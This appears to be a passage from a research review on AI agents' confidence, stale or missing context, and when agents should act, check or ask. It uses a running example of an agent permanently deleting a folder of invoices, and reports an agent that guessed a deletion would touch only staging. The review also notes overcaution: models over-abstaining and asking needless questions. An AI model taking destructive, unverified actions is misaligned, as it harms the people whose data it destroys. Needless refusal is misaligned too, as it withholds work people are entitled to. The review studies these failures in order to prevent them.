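Rescaling makes an agent's average confidence match its actual success rate. An operator who learns that GPT completes about a third of such tasks will not merge its patches without reading them. But to decide which patches to read first, the operator needs discrimination, meaning confidence scores that tend to be higher for correct patches than for incorrect ones, and rescaling cannot create it.

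An agent's confidence can also get better at separating successes from failures while becoming more inflated. When Kaddour and colleagues used the higher of GPT's estimates from before and after the work, the AUROC rose to 0.68, their best result for GPT, but overconfidence grew to 44 points. Rescaling these estimates would be worthwhile if the AUROC held up on new tasks. It may not, because this was one of several combinations they tried on the same 100 tasks.

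### Where stated confidence works better

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, report much better discrimination from agents in ALFWorld, the household simulation, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They asked the agents to state their confidence at every step and compared three ways of combining these values into one figure for the whole run. The results below are for an ordinary ReAct agent.

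| Figure used for the run | AUROC, ALFWorld | AUROC, WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence at the last step | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Average over all steps | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Lowest at any step | 0.67 | 0.61 |

Agents can therefore sometimes tell success from failure. The difference probably comes from what the agent can see at the end of the run. An ALFWorld agent still looking for the mug at the 50-step limit has plain evidence that it failed, while a coding agent with a wrong patch sees a patch that looks finished. But the last-step figure is available only when the run is over, which is too late to prevent an earlier irreversible action.

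These agents were still badly calibrated. The expected calibration error of their last-step confidence was 0.31 in ALFWorld and 0.34 in WebShop. Rescaling should help most in this case, because the predictions are already ordered well and only their values are wrong.

Zhang and colleagues then use the confidence to control the agent. They store each confidence score and its explanation in the agent's memory. If confidence falls below a threshold, the model reflects on the doubts it just stated, proposes three alternatives, and chooses the one with the most support, weighted by confidence. The success rate rose from 63.6% to 74.3% in ALFWorld and from 29.3% to 42.9% in WebShop. Sampling several lines of reasoning without this control reached 69.5% and 37.1%, so more than half of each gain might come from the extra attempts.

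The system turned the ReAct agent's failure into success on 14.3% of tasks and its success into failure on 3.6%. (The paper describes these figures as shares of ReAct's failures and successes, but they produce the 10.7-point gain in ALFWorld only as shares of all tasks.) Reflection often raised the agent's confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Successful runs tended to start with high confidence, which left less room for it to rise. Even so, an operator can't take a jump in confidence after reflection as a sign that the agent has fixed the problem.

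### Stated confidence and internal signals

A model generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer. It also calculates a probability for every possible next token, and on a multiple-choice question the probability of the chosen option can serve as a measure of confidence. Researchers with access to the model can also examine its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce those probabilities.

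In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability on 1,000 four-option factual questions. To get the stated confidence, they showed the model its own answer and had it choose from ten levels between "No chance" and "Almost certain".

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
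|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Token probability was better for every model. Rescaling had the same effect as it did with GPT's patches. It cut the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.03 or less and did not change the AUROC.

A model's activations sometimes contain more information about whether its answer is right than the model reports. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026), a philosophical paper on when an agent should follow its own self-criticism, cites a study by Orgad and colleagues. In that study, a simple classifier trained on one model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.85 on one dataset, compared with 0.74 when the model was asked whether its answer was true. The classifiers transferred poorly to other datasets. In the experiment by Kumaran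 and colleagues, a classifier trained on Gemma's activations reached an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below that of Gemma's token probability. If a model has learned something false, its activations may reflect the same mistake, so they can't be treated as a record of the truth.

These results also come from short answers, where a single token determines the answer. A tool call spans many tokens, and a high probability for the text of a delete command may mean only that the command follows naturally from the plan. Neither kind of signal can reflect a fact that never reached the model, such as that "exports-old" contains invoices, and outdated information raises a similar problem.

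### Do models act on their confidence?

An informative confidence signal protects against errors only if the agent uses it, and Kumaran and colleagues found that models do. They repeated the questions but added abstaining as a fifth option and a prompt that recommended caution. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, mostly those where its token probability had been low. Stated confidence also helped predict when each model would abstain, even after accounting for token probability. But GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

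To test for cause and effect, they shifted Gemma's activations, much as Tsui did, along the average difference between its activations on questions where it had been confident and on questions where it had not. The abstention rate on new questions was 28.2% without any shift, 7.0% with a shift towards confidence, and 66.5% with a shift the other way. Accuracy on the answered questions went from 53.7% to 59.2% between the two extremes, so the shift changed the model's willingness to answer far more than the quality of its answers. One weakness is that the difference in activations may have partly encoded the decision to abstain, because they defined confidence as the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining.

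In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported a less encouraging result. They gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer, and varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 10, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 10/11, or 91%. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, yet it and the nine other models kept answering almost every question. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference.

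Wang and colleagues then used software to enforce the rule, withholding any answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. For penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved, but they all stayed below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The software stopped many bad answers but let too many through because the models' stated confidence was too high.

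The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues separates these two faults. They offered each model nine coding jobs in sequence, chosen so that it could do half of them. The model gained a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, but those estimates were too high. After a few failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began turning down about half the jobs, and its profits rose. Turning jobs down at random would not have raised profits, so its estimates must have contained some useful information from the start, which had no effect while it was accepting nearly every job. GPT-4.1 was also shown its own failures, but its decisions hardly changed.

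The studies disagree less than they seem to. Kumaran and colleagues observed that a model can be more willing to abstain on doubtful questions. The same model could still fail to become more cautious when the penalty for errors rises, which Wang and colleagues tested. It may also be harder for a model to work out a confidence threshold from a penalty than to follow a stated one. When Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold, as in "abstain if you are less than 70% confident", models abstained more at higher thresholds. Gemma, however, largely failed to follow the instruction until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and picked the one that worked best.

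## What happens to confidence when information is partial or out of date?

An agent's context is partial if it lacks a fact that the right action depends on, such as the fact that "exports-old" contains invoices. It is stale if it contains information that was true when the agent read it but no longer is. Both problems limit what confidence can reveal, because a model bases its confidence on the text it has.

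### The same text an hour later

Suppose an agent looks up how many units of an item a warehouse has. The figure is right with probability 0.98, and in any given minute there is a 1% chance that the true number changes. If we ignore the small chance that it changes back, the probability that the reading is still right after t minutes is

0.98 × 0.99^t.

| Minutes since the reading | Probability that it is still right |
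|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.72 |
| 60 | 0.54 |
| 120 | 0.29 |

The text of the reading is identical in every row, so a model that relies on that text alone gives the same confidence each time. A confidence of 98% would be accurate at the start but far too high an hour later.

The general argument runs as follows:

1. A model's confidence depends only on its weights, its context and any randomness in how it generates text.
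2. Two situations can give the model the same context and still differ in a fact that decides whether an action is right.
3. Therefore, the model's confidence cannot tell those two situations apart.

This argument applies to token probabilities and activations as well as stated confidence, since the model computes all of them from the same input. It also applies to a second model that reviews the same context. The second premise is the one to check in a particular case, because contexts often contain clues. For example, a model can reasonably infer that a folder called "exports-old" is more likely to be disposable than one called "payroll-current". The argument applies to whatever uncertainty remains after the model has used every clue.

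An agent can be well calibrated even when its information is out of date. If it has the elapsed time and the rate of change, it can lower its confidence to 54% after an hour, and over many such readings it would be right 54% of the time. Suppose it holds 50 fresh readings, of which about 49 are right, and 50 hour-old readings, of which about 27 are right. If it states 98% confidence for the fresh readings and 54% for the old ones, it is calibrated. Its AUROC over all 100 readings is about 0.80, because age helps separate right readings from wrong ones. Within the old group, however, the AUROC is 0.5, because every reading gets the same 54%. The agent can estimate that about 23 of those 50 are wrong, but it has to look again to find out which.

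The chance that a reading is still right depends as much on how often the value changes as on how old the reading is. After an hour, the reading is 92% likely to be right if the value has a 0.1% chance of changing each minute, and 5% likely if that chance is 5%. An agent that sees only a timestamp has to guess the rate of change.

An agent can go wrong in three ways here, and they need different remedies:

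- **Missing facts** never reached the agent. It has to find them, or someone has to supply them.
- **Unseen changes** have made a true reading false. The agent has to read the source again, or something has to notify it.
- **Unused facts** are already in the context but do not affect what the agent does. Reading them again only adds a second copy.

At PocketOS, the agent guessed that deleting the volume would affect only the staging environment. It didn't know whether this was true, but it could have looked it up.

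### Guessing when a fact is missing

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports how models handle questions that leave out what they refer to. An invented example is "When was it founded?" with no company named, which a model can answer only by picking a company. The models gave 471 answers to such questions, and 52.0% were wrong. The model stated what it had assumed or pointed out that something was missing in only 27 of the 471.

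Hedging was a weak sign that an answer was wrong. Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions and 16.4% of their right ones. Based on these figures, about 49% of unhedged answers were wrong. Models hedged 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, and the difference from 27.3% is not statistically significant. However, nobody asked the models how confident they were, and they might report low confidence if asked.

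In an experiment in *The Civilization Framework* (2026) that restricted the tools for checking answers, average stated confidence was 45.5% and accuracy was 32.5%. That is overconfident, but much less so than the coding agents in the previous section. When a wrong answer came first, confidence rose to 69.2% while accuracy barely changed, at 34.0%. These results are exploratory and need repeating, but they suggest that extra text can raise a model's confidence even when the text contains no correct information.

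Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of missing information for agents that act, *AM-Bench*. They removed the goal, the context or the constraints (rules such as which data the agent may access) from each of 48 computer tasks. They then ran five models in four agent programs, for 2,880 runs per version. The table gives percentages of runs.

| What the agent was missing | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Both |
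|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| The goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Key context, such as which source to use | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| The constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Without the constraints, agents finished just as often as when they had full instructions, and every finished run broke a rule. The rule-breaking is partly a result of the study's design, because Huang and colleagues graded agents on rules that nobody had told them and supplied tools that would break those rules. An ordinary workplace would have fewer such traps. Still, the bottom row illustrates the argument well. A request with no goal looks incomplete, which gives the agent a reason to ask, but a request with an unstated rule gives it no such reason because the request looks complete.

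The agents' questions followed this pattern. Huang and colleagues estimated what the success rate would be if every agent that asked for information had then performed as well as it did with full instructions. The rate would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but would reach only 3.2% when constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about them. The study did not measure confidence, so it can't show whether the agents had doubts they didn't act on.

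*LHAW* (2026) notes that an agent can sometimes infer what is missing by exploring its environment instead of asking, for example by listing the contents of a folder. That would have been enough for "exports-old" if the files had clear names. It doesn't work for a rule that a manager knows but hasn't written down.

### Time that passes between messages

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests whether models take account of elapsed time. Its dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, ranging from stock markets, which change within seconds, to published regulations, which hardly change. Each conversation ends with a question that an earlier tool result would answer if it were still true. The model can answer from that result or call the tool again. Models aren't asked to state their confidence, but a model that answers from an old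 result is in effect trusting it.

Each conversation has three versions, which differ only in how long the user waited before the last question. At least five people judged each version, and Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. A model's score is

½ × (share of "call the tool" cases where it called + share of "answer directly" cases where it answered).

A model that always calls the tool scores ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, the same as guessing.

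Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. Scores near chance are unsurprising because the three versions of each conversation are then identical, though a model could still improve its score by checking stock prices more readily than regulations. Even with timestamps on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models called the tool more often, whether or not people wanted a new call. Models also called it more in longer conversations, as if they were responding to the number of turns rather than the time elapsed.

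Fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts written by six Qwen3 models contained a timestamp, which suggests one cause. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples clearly helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few other models. Training on some of the settings produced large gains on the rest, though only in models with up to 8 billion parameters. All the models are now old, so the 65% ceiling may not hold for current ones. The labels also record what people preferred, not whether the information had changed.

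Models can learn to use elapsed time when making decisions. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on choices such as whether to refresh a saved copy of some data, given how long the copy stays valid. It chose correctly in 98.9% of cases when the prompt included the elapsed time. Another version, which received the time as a number fed into its activations, scored 93.1%. Its accuracy fell to 55.1% without the time and to 33.2% when times were shuffled between examples, so wrong times hurt accuracy more than missing ones. Because the prompts stated the relevant limits, the model didn't have to estimate how fast anything changes. For simple expiry rules like these, Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code over a language model.

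### Files that change during a run

A source can also change while the agent is at work. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes an agent that maintains the software for an online shop. The agent reads a configuration file that sets free shipping for orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent reasons correctly from the outdated threshold and wrongly answers no.

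To test remedies, the experimenters built 40 tasks in which an agent had to answer a question from a set of files. In each task, at least one file contained a false statement when the agent read it, and they restored the original text straight afterwards. The table shows how many of the 40 answers matched the restored files.

| What the agent received after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
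|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| An alert naming the changed file | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A tool showing the changes, which it had to use before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Corrected context (the Concord system) | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The alert names the file but doesn't give its new contents, so its value depends on whether the agent reads the file again. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of 18 cases when it reread the file after an alert, and in 6 of 22 when it did not. The model itself decided whether to reread, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but the gap is large and the obvious explanation is that rereading gave the model the new contents.

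Concord, the system that Liu and colleagues propose, records which source each tool result came from. When the source changes, it corrects small differences directly in the agent's context. For larger ones, it removes the old text and makes the agent read the source again. Its perfect score comes from a small benchmark that its designers built for this problem. The prototype detects only edits made through one editing tool. It also doesn't update the agent's own conclusions. If the agent has already written "orders under 100 pay for shipping" into its plan, that line stays there after Concord corrects the file's text in the context.

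A cruder approach is to drop tool results by age, whether or not their sources have changed. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept only the five most recent sets of results, apart from error messages. The effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 11.7 points to a loss of 4.8, and strong models gained least. They aimed to cut clutter, and age is a poor guide to whether a result is still true, since a regulation from last year may still hold while a stock price from a minute ago does not.

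An agent can't detect some changes by checking again. In one test described in *GLOVE* (2026), the experimenters changed the meaning of "warm color" in a simulated shop from yellow to red but left the pages and instructions as they were. The agent could discover this only from the reward it got for its choices. That is acceptable when a wrong purchase does no harm, but if the action is irreversible, the agent learns of the change only after it has done something it can't undo.

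### Knowing the date and keeping the old plan

Sometimes the agent has the right information and even mentions it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user books an event and returns weeks later. In one, the user has a medical check-up on 6 May, with notes about fasting and documents. The user had earlier planned to rest that night and resume preparing the next day. On 5 June, the user asks how to spend the evening. The check-up date has passed, and there is no record of whether the user went.

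Su and colleagues examined 346 responses from the four of five models that showed their reasoning. All were from after the event date, and in each the model had looked up or received the current date. The reasoning noted that the event date had passed in 342 responses, but in 116 of those 342, the answer still treated the event as upcoming. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in its reasoning that 6 May was over, then told the user to copy down the details and try again tomorrow.

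The models could compare dates, and each answered at least 69 of 70 simple date questions correctly. Two models produced 111 of the 116 failures, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none in 84 responses. When the software supplied the date, the models treated the event as upcoming more often after a longer absence, in 18 of 93 answers after 30 days and 30 of 93 after 120 days.

Putting the current date in the prompt reduced the error from 71 to 28 of 118 matched cases. Stating that the event date had passed, so that the model didn't have to compare the dates itself, reduced it from 73 to 0 of 123. But the model could still assume, without evidence, that the user had attended the event. In 54% of the answers with that statement, it used wording associated with a completed event. The true share of unfounded assumptions is lower, because the word search also counted hedged mentions.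 The conversations were all synthetic and in Chinese, and language models did most of the scoring, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

### Memories that no longer hold

The STALE benchmark tests a harder version, in which the agent has to infer that an old memory no longer applies. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios such as a user who cycles to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. Nobody tells the assistant to forget the cycling. Three questions then test whether it has drawn the conclusion:

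- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question with a false premise asks for a maintenance plan, since the user rides every day.
- An ordinary request asks for a commute plan for the week.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. When the old and new statements were about the same fact, such as where the user lives, Gemini answered 92% of the direct questions correctly, but only 71% of the ordinary requests and 30% of the questions with a false premise. When a change in one fact implied a change in another, as with the leg and the bicycle, the figures were 69%, 55% and 14%. Some of the scenarios may be too strict. In one, a bark scorpion in the user's boot counts as proof that the user no longer lives in Portland, though the user might be on holiday.

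The false-premise results matter most for agents, because instructions often rest on premises. For example, an agent told to "delete the old exports, since finance has its own copies" would be acting on a claim that may no longer be true.

Better search of stored memories does not solve this. Chao and colleagues tested one memory system running on the small model GPT-4o-mini and found that the search returned the new information in 77.5% of the cases with a direct question or a false premise. When it did, the system still failed 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of those with a false premise. *PACMI* (2026) points out that ranking by relevance is not enough, because an outdated memory can still be highly relevant to the question.

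*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls it "state drift" when an agent acts on an old version of a fact even though the current one is in its context. Reasoning at length didn't help DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 84% without it and 76% with it, a difference that could be chance with only 50 items. Keeping an explicit record of the current state helped.

Chao and colleagues' own remedy works similarly. When new information arrives, their system identifies the older memories it affects and marks them as current, outdated or unresolved. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. On ordinary requests, however, GPT-4o-mini with this system scored only 32% and 43% for the two kinds of change, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any such system. Marking a memory as outdated is also safer than deleting it because, as *PACMI* notes, the memory may still be valid as a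 record of the past.

### Reading again, and the gap that remains

The most dependable remedy for unseen changes is to reread the source just before acting. In the warehouse example, if an operator wants a reading to be right with probability at least 0.95, then 0.98 × 0.99^t ≥ 0.95, so the reading can be at most about three minutes old. Rereading cannot raise the probability to 0.99, because even a fresh reading is right only 98% of the time.

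A gap also remains between the check and the action. If the agent acts five seconds after reading the value, the chance of a change in between is 1 − 0.99^(5/60), or about 0.08%. Over 10,000 such actions, the value would change in the gap about eight times. Asking a person to approve the action can make the gap much longer. If approval takes 15 minutes, the chance of a change rises to 14%, and the person may have approved the action based on an outdated value. The agent should read the value again after the approval, and ask the person again if it has changed.

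Faster checking narrows the gap between checking and acting but can't close it, and neither can notifications, because they can arrive after the action. To close it, the system that holds the data must check and act in one step. The agent sends a conditional request, such as "reserve 20 units only if the stock record is still version 41", and the database refuses if anyone has changed the record since. Waghmare and Sufi's guarded undo, which restored a file only if nobody had edited it in the meantime, applies the same idea to recovery. Many databases support conditional requests, but plenty of tools do not, and an email can't be sent on the condition that its recipient still works at the company. When a tool doesn't support such conditions, the gap is one reason for an agent to pause before an action it cannot undo.

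A conditional request also makes the server check only the facts specified in the condition. The disk-cleaning agent could ask the server to delete "exports-old" only if nothing in the folder had changed since the listing. Nothing had changed in fourteen months, so the server would accept the request and delete the invoices.

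## When should an agent act, check first or ask?

Before deleting "exports-old", the disk-cleaning agent could have looked for more evidence or asked someone who knew what the folder contained. Asking about everything would save nobody any work, but an agent will sooner or later delete something like the invoices if it never asks. Whether it should act, check first or ask depends on how likely it is to be right, how much harm an error would do, and how much effort it would take to find out.

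### The decision rule

Suppose an action gains B if it is right and loses L if it is wrong, and the agent is right with probability p. On average, acting is worth pB − (1 − p)L. Asking costs c, which covers the delay and the other person's time. If that person settles the matter, the agent can then do the right thing whatever the answer is, so asking is worth B − c. Asking is therefore better when B − c is greater than pB − (1 − p)L, which simplifies to

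c < (1 − p)(B + L).

The right-hand side is the chance of an error multiplied by the difference between a good outcome and a bad one. The agent should therefore ask whenever p is below 1 − c/(B + L).

If B = 1, c = 0.5 and L = 1, the agent should ask when p is below 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. If L rises to 99, it should ask when p is below 1 − 0.5/100 = 0.995. An agent that is 90% likely to be right should therefore act when L is 1 and ask when L is 99.

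Sometimes an answer can prevent a wrong action without leading to a useful one, for example when the finance team says to keep the folder and there is nothing else to delete. Asking is then worth pB − c, and it is better than acting without asking when c < (1 − p)L. This lowers the first threshold from 75% to 50% but leaves the second at about 99.5%.

The rule accounts for irreversibility only through L, which is higher when an action can't be undone. A wrong deletion does little harm if someone can restore the folder in time. The agent often lacks the information to estimate L well. It did not know about the invoices, so it would have put L close to zero. An operator can instead set a high L in advance for every permanent deletion.

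### What overconfidence does to the rule

An overconfident agent uses too high a p in the rule, so it acts when it should ask. The table shows two examples, with B = 1 and c = 0.5 as before. The first uses numbers close to Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate and success rate on coding tasks, and the second uses invented numbers.

| Stated confidence | True chance of being right | L = 1 | L = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
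| 99% | 22% | Acts, which is 1.06 worse than asking | Asks, correctly |
| 99.9% | 98% | Acts, correctly | Acts, which is 1.50 worse than asking |

An error of two percentage points in confidence is enough to change the decision at high stakes, while at low stakes only a large error changes it. The first agent does not act at high stakes only because its stated confidence of 99% happens to fall just below the threshold. If it stated 99.6%, it would act, and the result would be 77.5 worse than asking.

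A threshold of 99.5% is also very hard to verify. An operator would need about 600 independent trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that an agent is right at least that often. Rescaling the agent's confidence does not help much if it barely separates successes from failures. A coding agent that succeeds on a third of its tasks would then have a rescaled confidence of about 33% on every task, so it would always have to ask, even at low stakes.

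This makes a cruder rule attractive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent ask if its confidence is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds its budget. The agent therefore asks before any irreversible action, however confident it is. The drawback is that it must also ask when little is at stake, such as before deleting old logs that nobody reads.

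### The value of waiting

Information sometimes arrives without anyone having to ask for it. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that this can be a reason to delay an irreversible choice. Someone deciding whether to build on a wild valley can wait and still build next year, but they can't restore the valley after building. If they compare only the expected benefits of building now and never building, they will build too readily, because they ignore the value of deciding later with better information.

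Suppose "exports-old" is 97% likely to be disposable (the numbers here are invented). Deleting it gains 1 if it is disposable and loses 20 if it isn't. Waiting a day loses 0.1, but the finance system's overnight job will show whether anyone needs it.

| | Delete today | Wait a day, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can restore the folder | 0.97 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.37 | 0.97 − 0.1 = 0.87 |
| Someone can restore it at a cost of 0.2 | 0.97 − 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.96 | 0.97 − 0.1 = 0.87 |

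Deleting today has a positive expected value in both rows, but waiting is better when the deletion is permanent. The agent could also make the action reversible by moving the folder to other storage for a month, which frees the disk and leaves time for someone to object.

Waiting helps only if the agent learns something that could change its decision. If it learns nothing from the overnight job, the delay is a pure loss. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If the disk fills up tonight and the server stops accepting orders, the company cannot recover those sales by deleting the folder tomorrow.

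### Searching before asking

An agent can also look for the answer itself. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person's attention. They credit Horvitz with proposing in 1999 that software weigh expected benefits and drawbacks when deciding whether to act or involve its user.

In their model, an answer is somewhere in the agent's records with probability r, and if it is there, each search finds it with probability a. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

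r × a × (1 − a)^k / (1 − r + r × (1 − a)^k).

If r is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The next three have chances of 21%, 14% and 8%, because each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. At some point, another search is no longer worthwhile, and the agent should ask.

An agent with other work to do may do better by asking early, because the person can reply while it continues. But each question delays the answers to other agents' questions. Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, the combined time and effort it required was on average within 0.07% of the minimum and 18% to 31% below that of three standard rules. The model assumes that every answer is correct, so these gains don't come from preventing errors.

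In the decision rule, c is higher when the person is busy. If c doubles from 0.5 to 1, the threshold falls from 75% to 50% when L is 1, but only from 99.5% to 99% when L is 99. An agent therefore has good reason to skip minor questions to a busy person, but rarely has reason to skip one about a serious loss.

### Reflection before acting

Some methods have the model review its work before it takes the next action. In *Devil's Advocate*, Wang and colleagues had a GPT-4 agent prepare alternatives before each click. It completed 23.5% of WebArena's 812 tasks on simulated websites. This was 3.5 points better than earlier methods that also worked without examples, and the agent needed 45% fewer trials and changes of plan.

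However, the agent carries out its original action before it tries any alternative, so this review does not prevent a bad first choice. If that choice were to click "Reorder", the agent would already have placed the order.

*Reflect before Act* (Zeng, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces REBACT, a method in which an agent reviews its earlier actions before it takes the next one. At each step, the model decides in a single call whether an earlier action was wrong and what to do next. If it finds an error, the agent carries out a corrected action first. The table shows success rates with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ADaPT is an earlier method that splits a failed task into smaller ones, and TextCraft is a text game about crafting objects.

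| Benchmark | Tasks | ReAct | ADaPT | REBACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 100 | 29% | 37% | 61% |
| ALFWorld | 134 | 91.8% | 83.6% | 98.5% |
| TextCraft | 200 | 80% | 99% | 99.5% |

The gain on WebShop is large, and REBACT also used 57% fewer model calls there than ADaPT, so extra computation does not explain the gain. On TextCraft, REBACT leads ADaPT by a single task. These environments mostly let an agent try again after a mistake, which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge is not always possible elsewhere. For example, an agent can't edit a sent email, so they suggest sending a follow-up message to correct any errors.

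Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira (2026), in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, tested a check that can stop an action before the agent takes it. Their software compares each proposed action with the actions currently possible in ScienceWorld, then repairs or drops any that do not match. If the agent seems stuck, a critic model suggests a few corrective steps. Together, these additions raised the success rate from 24.0% to 41.3%.

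The software dropped about 20 actions per run, while the critic stepped in only once or twice. When the researchers raised the critic's call limit from three to six, the agent's average score fell from 64.3 to 53.0, just above the 51.7 it scored without any checks. The list probably produced most of the gain, and it came from the simulator, not from the model's judgement. On a real server, a similar list would show only that deleting "exports-old" is possible.

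### A reviewer with the same blind spots

A review before acting is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than it causes. Suppose it costs k, stops a share s of wrong actions, and also blocks a share f of right ones. Compared with acting straight away, it gains

s × (1 − p) × L − f × p × B − k.

Suppose p is 0.95, L is 20, B is 1, f is 0.1 and k is 0.05. A review that stops 80% of wrong actions gains 0.80 − 0.095 − 0.05, or about 0.66. A review that stops only 10% of them loses about 0.05, because it stops too few wrong actions and still blocks some right ones.

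If the reviewer is the same model as the agent, s may be low in the cases that matter, because the reviewer may share the agent's misreading and lack the same facts. Agolli also cites studies in which models used as evaluators favoured their own outputs, including wrong ones. Operators should therefore measure s on errors the agent has actually made, not on planted ones.

### How scoring rewards agents for proceeding

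*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that current training and evaluation methods give agents a "compliance bias", a tendency to act when they should pause. The bias may begin in training, because people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer confident ones that complete the task. Benchmarks reinforce it. In AgentBench's database tasks, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked it. In WebArena, an agent that spends steps on checking may reach the step limit and score nothing.

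Such benchmarks set L to zero in the decision rule. An agent scores 1 for success and 0 for either failing or pausing. Its expected score is therefore p if it acts and 0 if it pauses, so it should guess even with a 1% chance of being right. Kapoor and colleagues, cited by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, found that some graders of web agents gave zero both to an agent that held back and to one that leaked a user's credit card.

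Poor scoring can also reward doing nothing. Another study they cite found that an agent that gave only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, higher than GPT-4o. To distinguish good judgement from a habit of always acting or never acting, a benchmark needs pairs of closely matched cases, one where the agent should act and one where it should pause.

### Pausing when a requirement is missing

The proposed alternative is informed abstention, in which the agent pauses before a tool call, names what is missing and takes a specific step to get it. Any of three gaps triggers the pause. The examples come from the paper's test scenarios.

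| Gap | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the call lacks required information | "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", when the company has two Sarahs | Ask which Sarah, and for the reason that the payment form requires |
| Verification: the agent can't confirm the current state or the result of an action | A restarted server has not yet reported that it is running | Make one limited check, then hand over to a person if that fails |
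| Authority: nobody has explicitly approved a binding or high-impact action | "Pay a $5,000 bonus to Sarah Smith" | State exactly what it will do and ask for approval |

These triggers depend on what the operation requires, not on the agent's confidence. A model may be 95% confident that the user means Sarah Jones, but the user still has not said so. Software can detect a missing field without relying on the model's judgement. The organisation also decides in advance which actions need approval, so neither the model's own reasoning nor a malicious web page can remove that requirement.

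The decision rule also does not account for permission. If B is large enough, the rule favours acting even when nobody has authorised the action. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore treats authorisation as a requirement that no expected benefit can outweigh.

This approach protects only against gaps that someone has anticipated. A delete command usually requires only a path, so the request to delete "exports-old" would pass the check for missing information. An operator could also require a confirmed backup, or approval for every permanent deletion.

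### A preliminary test

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested their system on 144 simulated tasks in personnel and server management. In 120 tasks, something needed was missing. In the other 24, the user had provided everything, including approval. The first figure in each cell of the table is the share of hazardous tasks in which the agent or software blocked the action. The second, which they call usability, is the share of approved tasks that the agent completed without unnecessary questions.

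| Model | No pausing policy | Policy in the prompt | Software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 87.5% / 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 25% | 76% / 4% | 91% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
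| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% / 54% | 78% / 67% | 88% / 83% |

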